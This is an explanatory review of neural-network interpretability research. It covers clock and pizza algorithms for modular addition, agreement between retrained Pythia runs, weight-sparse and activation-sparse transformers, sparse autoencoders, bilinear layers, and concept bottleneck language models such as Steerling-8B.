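Researchers have also used addition on a clock to test whether a network's architecture determines the algorithm it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59. Their two main models both learned vectors for the numbers that formed circles, but seemed to use these circles differently.

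The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles. This requires multiplying their sines and cosines, as in $\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$, and attention can do this multiplication.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock with 0 at 0 degrees, the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies directly opposite, at 195 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 on the clock have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. It can do that with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

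The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give a weak signal. The networks used several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, which compensates for this. The pizza model was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, while the clock model was 100% accurate with three.

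The two models differed only in their attention. The pizza model gave every token the same fixed weight, while the clock model had ordinary learned attention. Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

This comparison leaves out most of their successful networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had nearly perfect circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still calls the circle a robust finding across many studies of this task, and attributes it to the task's geometry.

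### Are they the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and fully connected networks all follow one template. The template resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

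In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. With 59 numbers in their usual order, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994, so the circle barely separates them. On a circle where consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, the next number scores −0.24. The team proves that the number of randomly chosen circles needed to separate the right answer clearly from all the others grows only with the logarithm of the count of numbers.

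*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) challenges the distinction more directly. It examines the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues published. In both models, the ReLU inputs of the neurons that use a given circle form the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Two dimensions explain more than 99% of the variance in these inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm, as originally described, does not occur naturally in practice.

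Architecture still affects what these networks learn. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a fully connected network forms a disc if it receives the sum of the two numbers' vectors, but a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if it receives the vectors side by side. They count the two shapes as one family because flattening the torus produces the disc. McCracken and colleagues found that a fully connected network with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learns about 29 circles for 59 numbers, one for every possible spacing. Adding a second layer or letting the network learn its input codes reduces the number of circles to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

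The reply makes a strong case that the clock and pizza models start their calculations in the same way, but the models still differ in how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured independence from that distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the pizza model and 0.85 for the clock. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the definition ignores, as with weak and strong universality.

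### Retraining language models

Few language models are trained more than once, because training them is expensive. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of five Pythia models nine more times, for a total of ten runs per size including the originals. The models have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The new seeds changed both the initial weights and the order of the training text.

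Average accuracy was similar for nearly all runs of the same size, but individual answers were not. The team compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If each question has four equally popular options, so that $p_e$ is 25%, this means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

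Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, when the models had learned very little. The team thinks all the runs were choosing the same wrong default answers at that stage. High agreement therefore doesn't always mean that runs have learned the same thing about a task.

The team also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' activity. The classifiers did about equally well across seeds, which suggests the runs encode similar information, though they may encode it differently.

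Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had sudden rises in loss and lower final accuracy. Statistics of their weights diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. But these statistics did not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

A few other groups have retrained larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues cite ten training runs of a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model, although the intermediate checkpoints are not public. These models are still far smaller than today's leading ones, so there is little direct evidence about whether runs agree at the largest scale.

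### Are the features the same up to a rotation?

A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Rotating this list and adjusting the layers' weights to match leaves the model's outputs essentially unchanged. Two runs could therefore have the same features but store them along different directions.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that this accounts for most of the difference between runs. The evidence comes from several copies of a transformer with 104,000 weights, trained to keep track of nested brackets, and nine Pythia models with 70 million weights each. The test has three steps:

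1. Give two runs the same text and record their activity.
2. Find the rotation that brings the second run's activity closest to the first's.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the first run and use it to reconstruct the second run's activity, with and without the rotation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

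A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The average scores at different points in the Pythia models ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 without the rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 with it. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the runs showed no sign of preferring the same directions.

These scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they appear. In the small transformer, the autoencoder scored 0.98 to 0.99 on the rotated activity of other runs, but it also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity. Good reconstruction may therefore show mainly that the runs' activity has a similar mean and covariance once rotated.

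A more direct test checks whether each dictionary item activates on the same words in both runs. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of items had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation reveals substantial overlap, but many items still behave differently in the two runs.

When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia run, most items in one autoencoder's dictionary had a close match in another's without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, because two dictionaries that differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions should have almost no close matches. The autoencoders may have started with the same random weights and kept some of that structure.

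The weights did not match either. In the small transformer, the error between two runs' weights was at least 0.26 after the best alignment, and McCann had set 0.001 as the standard for a match.

Freezing part of the network at the same weights in every run can give the runs some directions in common. When all the small transformers had the same frozen input and output weights, adding one run's direction for nesting depth to another run's activity changed the second run's outputs by about the expected amount. The Pythia runs had no weights in common, and none of the three directions McCann tested transferred this way.

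### Sorting the causes

Agreement between runs has several causes, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of network.

| Cause | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike | Strong for small recurrent networks, little tested elsewhere |
| Data | Diffusion models trained on separate but similar sets of images generated similar pictures, and agreed less when the sets differed | Strong for image diffusion, weak for language models |
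| Optimisation | Feature learning and penalties changed how much recurrent networks agreed, and a different training objective found solutions that ordinary training misses | Strong for small recurrent networks |
| Scale | Wider recurrent networks agreed more when feature learning was held constant | Moderate for recurrent networks, weak for language models |
| Architecture | Changing how a network receives or combines two numbers changed the structures it learned | Strong that it changes the solution, weaker that it makes runs agree |

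The evidence on architecture is mixed because most of these experiments compare the typical solutions of different architectures rather than how much each architecture's runs vary. Chughtai and colleagues did 50 runs on card shuffles, but all with the same architecture. A direct test would train each architecture from many seeds on the same data, with the same optimiser and to similar final accuracy, and compare how much the runs vary.

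## Do structural constraints make what a network learns easier to interpret?

Even if an architecture leads every training run to the same solution, people may not be able to understand that solution. Experiments on this question use at least four meanings of "interpretable":

- A small circuit can carry out a behaviour by itself, so there is less to explain.
- Each unit responds to one concept. Researchers call such a unit monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic.
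- Units match the labels that people give to the data, such as "striped belly" for a photograph of a bird.
- Changing a unit, or the concept it stands for, has the effect that the unit's description predicts.

### Why one unit responds to several concepts

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if it gives each concept a direction in the space of activity instead of a unit of its own. For example, two units can represent three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart:

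$$A = (1, 0), \quad B = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad C = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The first unit responds to all three concepts. To detect a concept, the next layer can take the inner product of the activity with that concept's direction and apply ReLU. If only $A$ is present, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the result is exact. If $B$ and $C$ are both present, the activity is $(-1, 0)$, and the inner products for $B$ and $C$ are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together.

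Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced superposition in *Sparse Transformer*. They built a language model whose neurons mostly respond to one concept each, then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the dense layer combined about 150 of the original neurons.

### Transformers with few connections

One way to discourage superposition is to limit the number of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. Each training step has two parts:

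1. The optimiser updates every weight, including those at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the entries that are largest in size and sets the rest to zero.

The number of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough, so the team sets the number of connections and training determines which ones remain. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also kept only the largest quarter of activations in most parts of the network.

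Each neuron has so few connections that it can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many entries would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For example, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A pruning algorithm then searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node $i$ has a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the algorithm keeps the node and 0 if it removes it:

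$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activity and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training text. A removed node has a constant value, so it carries no information about the input. The algorithm adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps. The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them form the circuit.

At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

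Researchers then spent about a day studying each of three circuits. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string.

The circuit for closing nested lists let the researchers correctly predict a mistake. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than circuit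 size that the explanation is right, because the prediction was tested on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

However, the team could only partly interpret the circuit that tracks a variable's type, and some nodes in circuits for complex tasks still combined several concepts.

### What sparse weights cost

For a model of fixed size, having fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes circuits smaller and improves prediction. The wider model has more possible positions for its non-zero weights and fewer of them per neuron. However, interpretability was difficult to preserve beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

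Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because their non-zero weights are scattered too irregularly for a GPU's dense multiplication circuits. On one common GPU, those circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the GPU's other circuits. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to become more efficient, but they don't think they can ever match dense ones, so they rule out building leading models this way.

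They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. Researchers can then change one readable node in the sparse model and apply the translated change to the dense model. Changing the node for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model, so they show only that the method can work.

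### Do the circuits match what the full model does?

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

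Drori then found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
- Some nodes changed their role. One node in a pruned circuit indicated the gender of the first name in a sentence, but in the full model its activity at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name.
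- Some circuits failed on new inputs. The task was to choose the pronoun that matches the first of two names, and the prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name. Many of the circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

Layer normalisation is part of the problem. If many nodes each push weakly toward the right answer, pruning can keep a few of them and let the normalisation's rescaling amplify them. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

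Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. It also applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. This usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that they may be less faithful. Gao and colleagues agree that their circuits don't meet the strictest tests of faithfulness. The 16-fold reduction is therefore good evidence that sparse models can do these tasks with few parts, but weaker evidence that the full models work the same way.

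Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by testing one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set the weight to zero, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to describe what those places have in common. For example, one weight mattered mainly near verbs of speech such as "shouted".

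They score each description by restoring the weight only where the description applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the description applies leaves the loss 0.002 above its original value, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else recovers 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and $1 - 0.1$, which is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The strict version of the test requires the average score over ten new samples of text to pass reliably.

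| Model | Non-zero weights that pass on one new sample | Pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture apart from the sparsity, so they give the fairest comparison. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable description by a factor of about six, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in both sparse models still failed the strict test. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

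### Limiting activity instead of connections

Korznikov and colleagues left the connections dense and limited how many neurons can be active at once. In each fully connected part of their transformer, only the $K$ most active neurons keep their values:

$$\text{output} = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

Their main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers, each with 8,192 of these neurons, of which 8 can be active for any token. To score a neuron, a language model described the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

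| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone helped a little, and sparsity helped much more. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one to reach the same loss. Based on 35 models, the team estimated that reducing active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

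The team also extracted circuits for 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons kept at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The team found the circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's doubts apply to these circuits too.

Sparse activity doesn't always reduce performance. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to turn images and their matching captions into similar vectors. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed only the last step, making the final vector 72 times longer (55,296 entries) and applying ReLU so that no entry could be negative. After training on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs, only 0.66% of the entries were active for a typical input.

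The sparse model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six image classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for a dense baseline. On ImageNet, the best known of the six, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.1%. When matching images with captions, the sparse model ranked the right image first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the baseline. The team suggests that the sparse vectors focus on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. In smaller experiments, using ReLU without the longer vector lowered accuracy, as did forcing activity to be sparse from the start of training.

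Qin and colleagues compared their features with those of two public sparse autoencoders for existing CLIP models. Their measure, Clarity, is the average similarity between images that activate the same feature.

| Features | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, web images | Features that ever activate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the data set | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
| Prisma autoencoder | 0.519 | 0.509 | 45% |
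| Daujotas autoencoder | 0.521 | 0.450 | 41% |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.542 | 88% |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 0.559 | 0.557 | 86% |

On ImageNet, Sparse CLIP's lead over the baseline is about twice that of the autoencoders, but the comparison isn't controlled because the autoencoders were fitted to different CLIP models. A fairer test would fit autoencoders of the same size to Sparse CLIP's dense baseline.

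Most Sparse CLIP features respond to both images and words, so researchers can name a feature after the words that activate it most. When the team connected the sparser version to a language model, boosting the features for "cat" and suppressing those for "dog" changed the model's description of a picture accordingly. Strongly boosting many features made the output incoherent.

Sparse CLIP probably avoids most of the accuracy loss from sparsity because it constrains only the last step. The layers that compute the features are still dense, so the method makes the network's output easier to read but doesn't explain how the network produces it. The longer vector also adds 14% to the weights of the image network, and the team doesn't know how much of the accuracy comes from them.

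### Layers that can be analysed from their weights

Sparsity is not the only constraint that might help. The ReLU function makes a layer hard to analyse because each unit's effect depends on whether the input switches it on. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a layer without such a function. It multiplies two weighted sums together, entry by entry:

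$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Any output of this layer, such as the score for the digit 5, is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. One can write it as $x^\top Q x$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights, and split it into independent patterns:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^\top x)^2$$

The vectors $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the strength and sign of each pattern. This decomposition is exact and requires no data. For example, the output $2x_1x_2$ equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. The first pattern raises the output when the two inputs agree, and the second lowers it when they differ.

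In networks with one bilinear layer trained on handwritten digits, only a few patterns for each digit had much effect. The strongest patterns for the digit 5 detected its top stroke and its lower curve. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The researchers also recovered a hidden target image using only the weights of a network that labelled digits by their similarity to it.

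The strongest patterns were also fairly repeatable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. Similarity was generally higher between larger networks. But the architecture alone didn't make the patterns readable. Without regularisation, they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, and adding noise to the training images made them look more like digits.

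In language models, bilinear layers reached the same loss as a widely used alternative when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. They are harder to interpret there, because a layer's inputs and outputs are not pixels and digits. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in a layer's inputs and outputs, then used the layer's weights to explain how those features interact. They found, for example, a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

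### A prior in the tool instead of the network

A sparse autoencoder leaves the network as it is and looks for a readable description of its activity. For an activity vector $x$, it calculates a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one item in the dictionary, and $z$ specifies how much of each item to use. Training minimises the reconstruction error, and either adds a penalty on the size of $z$ or allows only its $K$ largest entries to be non-zero. In the earlier example with two units, a dictionary with items along $A$, $B$ and $C$ would encode the activity $(-1, 0)$ as $(0, 1, 1)$, showing that $B$ and $C$ are present.

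The sparsity here is a prior in the tool, so if it is wrong, researchers get a misleading description of the network, but the network works as before. A wrong prior in the network itself may make the network perform worse.

Korznikov and colleagues could check such descriptions because they knew which neurons produced their sparse model's activity. They gave an autoencoder the right number of dictionary items, both in total and active at once. On average, a true neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest dictionary item. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was only about 4%, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the units the network uses.

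Autoencoders for images also contain a less obvious assumption. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that the usual loss treats every patch of an image separately. Shuffling the patches doesn't change it, although neighbouring patches often show the same object. As a result, several dictionary items may each cover scattered parts of one object. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code for each patch $i$ into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part $r_i$. It adds a penalty over pairs of neighbouring patches, along with a term that limits the size of the local part:

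$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\left(\|s_i - s_j\|^2 - \|r_i - r_j\|^2\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between two patches, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The smooth parts of neighbouring patches should agree, and their local parts should differ, as they would at an edge or a small object.

The team tested this on DINOv2, a standard image network, using photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each kind of object, they found the dictionary item that detected it best and compared its accuracy with a classifier trained on the labels. In one common type of autoencoder, the penalty raised the average from 57.5% to 65.4% of the classifier's accuracy. A measure of how well codes follow region borders also rose from 15.5 to 25.9, although the penalty encourages that directly.

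Reconstruction got worse, mostly for fine detail. The share of variance explained was 0.11 lower than a standard autoencoder's for patterns that change slowly across the image, and 0.37 lower for patterns that change quickly. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they think concepts lie mainly in the slowly changing patterns. But the network may also use the fine detail, and if so, the description is easier to read partly because it omits some of what the network does.

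A prior in the interpretability tool can also improve reconstruction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds in the assumption that concepts form a hierarchy. Each general item in the autoencoder's dictionary, such as "dog", has a small dictionary of more specific items, such as "corgi". At most one of these specific items can be active at a time, and only when the general item is active.

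This hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed activity from Gemma 2-2B, a Google language model, more accurately than a standard autoencoder with the same number of general items. This is partly because the specific items add capacity, though they add little computation. The hierarchical autoencoder also showed less absorption, a fault in which a general item sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. Translations of a sentence also shared more items. English and French versions had about 3.8 of their eight most active items in common at the end of a sentence, compared with 3.1 for the standard autoencoder.

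### Readable mechanisms in ordinary networks

Some networks without these constraints also have mechanisms that people can describe, such as those that small plain transformers learned for handling rotations and shifts. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit in their sparse model to predict an error, and their dense models made it too. Sparse and dense models also tended to do badly on the same tokens, with about as much agreement as between dense models trained from different seeds. Dense models may therefore contain similar mechanisms that are harder to isolate, although similar errors don't prove it.

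Locality and weight sharing can make a network more predictable without making its units easy to interpret. The closed-form theory of diffusion models predicts many of the images a convolutional network will generate, but it doesn't assign a concept to any unit.

### When the measures disagree

One change can improve one measure of interpretability and worsen another. Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values to test whether it could work as a simple switch. For a fixed total number of weights, models with more non-zero weights generally did better on this test, although their circuits were larger. The results were noisy, and a node that fails the test can still be understandable. For example, one node took three values, one each for being outside a list, inside one list and inside a nested list.

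In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared dictionary items' agreement with human labels to their response to changes in the input. They matched items to labels in bird photographs, then edited the photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as making a plain breast spotted. An item that stands for spots should become active after that edit.

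In one type of autoencoder, agreement with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 items, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an item that merely occurs together with a label. On photographs of everyday scenes, the two measures were almost uncorrelated when several items could match one label, and negatively correlated when only one could.

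The team also checked whether common measures can distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones. A measure of how consistently an item responds to similar images barely changed when they replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one, or even with random activity. A measure of how well the code preserves each image's neighbours was higher for the untrained autoencoder. Only label matching and the response to edits distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones on both sets of photographs.

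Ratings by language models need similar care. Muchane and colleagues avoided general-purpose ratings because earlier work had found them misleading, particularly for abstract features. Korznikov and colleagues used such ratings to score neurons, but they applied the same procedure to the dense models, so the difference between the models is more reliable than the scores.

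## What happens when people choose the concepts in advance?

Sparse weights and sparse activity make a network's parts simpler, but people still have to work out what each part stands for after training. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers name the concepts before training. The network estimates how strongly each concept is present and bases its answer on those estimates. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020.

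### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a network classifies photographs of birds as woodpeckers or hawks. Its first part estimates three concepts that people have labelled in the training photographs. For each bird, its final layer multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results.

| Concept | Estimate | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
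| Hooked bill | 0.2 | −2 | 4 |
| Red crown | 0.8 | 3 | −1 |

The woodpecker scores $0.9 - 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.9$ and the hawk scores $0.9 + 0.8 - 0.8 = 0.9$, so the network answers "woodpecker", mainly because of its estimate for the red crown. If a person sees that the bird has no red crown, they can set that estimate to 0. The woodpecker's score then falls to 0.5 and the hawk's rises to 1.7, so the answer changes to "hawk".

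Training uses one loss for the concept estimates and another for the final answer. The list of concepts is a strong prior because the final layer receives only the estimates, not the photograph. However, the network can encode extra information in the estimates, which bypasses this restriction.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept unit carries information that its name doesn't describe. For example, a unit named "sports" might output 0.9 for articles about men's sport and 0.7 for articles about women's sport. Both values mean that the article is about sport, but the next layer can use the difference to separate men's sport from women's. Training encourages this whenever the extra information improves the final answer.

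Researchers can test for leakage by replacing every estimate with the true label, 1 or 0, and measuring accuracy on the final task again. If accuracy falls, the estimates probably carried extra information, although the final layer may just be poorly adapted to exact values. Researchers can also train a small classifier to predict gender from the sports unit alone, or delete the unit and check whether the network loses information about anything besides sport. To prevent leakage, Koh and colleagues trained the concept estimator separately from the final part of the network, which received the true labels during training.

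### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Guide Labs announced its release in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and described its design and training in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Guide Labs chose the procedure for finding the concepts more than the concepts themselves. It used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and had the language model name each cluster. The company then merged near-duplicates and added short lists for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to AI alignment. A smaller network labeled the training text with the resulting 33,732 concepts.

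To check the names, Guide Labs showed nine people the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. For 34 of these concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people gave the same words. This is good evidence that the names suit the text, but it doesn't show that the network's units match the names.

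Steerling's transformer produces a vector $h$ for each token. An ordinary model would pass $h$ straight to the output layer, but Steerling first splits it into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{labelled}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{discovered}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $k_i$ is the estimated strength of a labelled concept and $K_i$ is that concept's learned vector. The discovered concepts have strengths $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$. They have no labels, and the model learns them during training. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's account of running the model, gives their number as 101,196. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave out.

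The score for each possible output word $y$ is the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$, so it splits in the same way. Labelled concept $i$ contributes $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$. For example, if a concept has strength 0.5 and the inner product of its vector with $W_y$ is 3, it adds 1.5 to the word's score. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each token.

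In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to one passage of the reply were "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094). "Small Number Representations" (0.0085) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064) came next, and these concern the wording more than the advice.

### How Steerling learns its concepts

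Guide Labs trained the transformer and the concept units together, using four losses:

- The language modelling loss measures how well the model fills in hidden words. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it can fill in several words of a block at once.
- The concept loss compares the estimated concepts with the labels for each passage.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of $h$ that the correct labelled concepts leave over.
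- The independence loss penalises correlation between the labelled and discovered parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

The labels say only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage. The concept loss therefore combines the estimates for the passage's tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$P_i = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$$

For three tokens with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. One high estimate anywhere in the passage is enough to make the loss low, so the loss doesn't train the model to identify which words express the concept.

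To limit leakage, the training program replaced the estimated labelled concepts with the correct ones, every time at first and half the time by the end of the main training run. During a shorter second stage, the share fell to zero, so the language modelling loss could again push extra information into the estimates. Guide Labs reports four interpretability measures, none of which directly tests for leakage.

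### Capability and interpretability at larger scale

Guide Labs ran the evaluations of Steerling itself. To measure how much the concept units hurt performance, it trained small language models with and without them, using different amounts of compute. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes the penalty in an earlier comparison as small and constant. In the later experiments, the scaling exponent for loss rose from 0.060 to 0.070 in models that predict the next word, and from 0.053 to 0.072 in diffusion models.

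The steeper curves don't mean that concepts make scaling more efficient. The concept library was the same size in every model, so the concept units made up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling. Guide Labs thinks the library's larger share of the smallest models raised their losses and made the curves look steeper.

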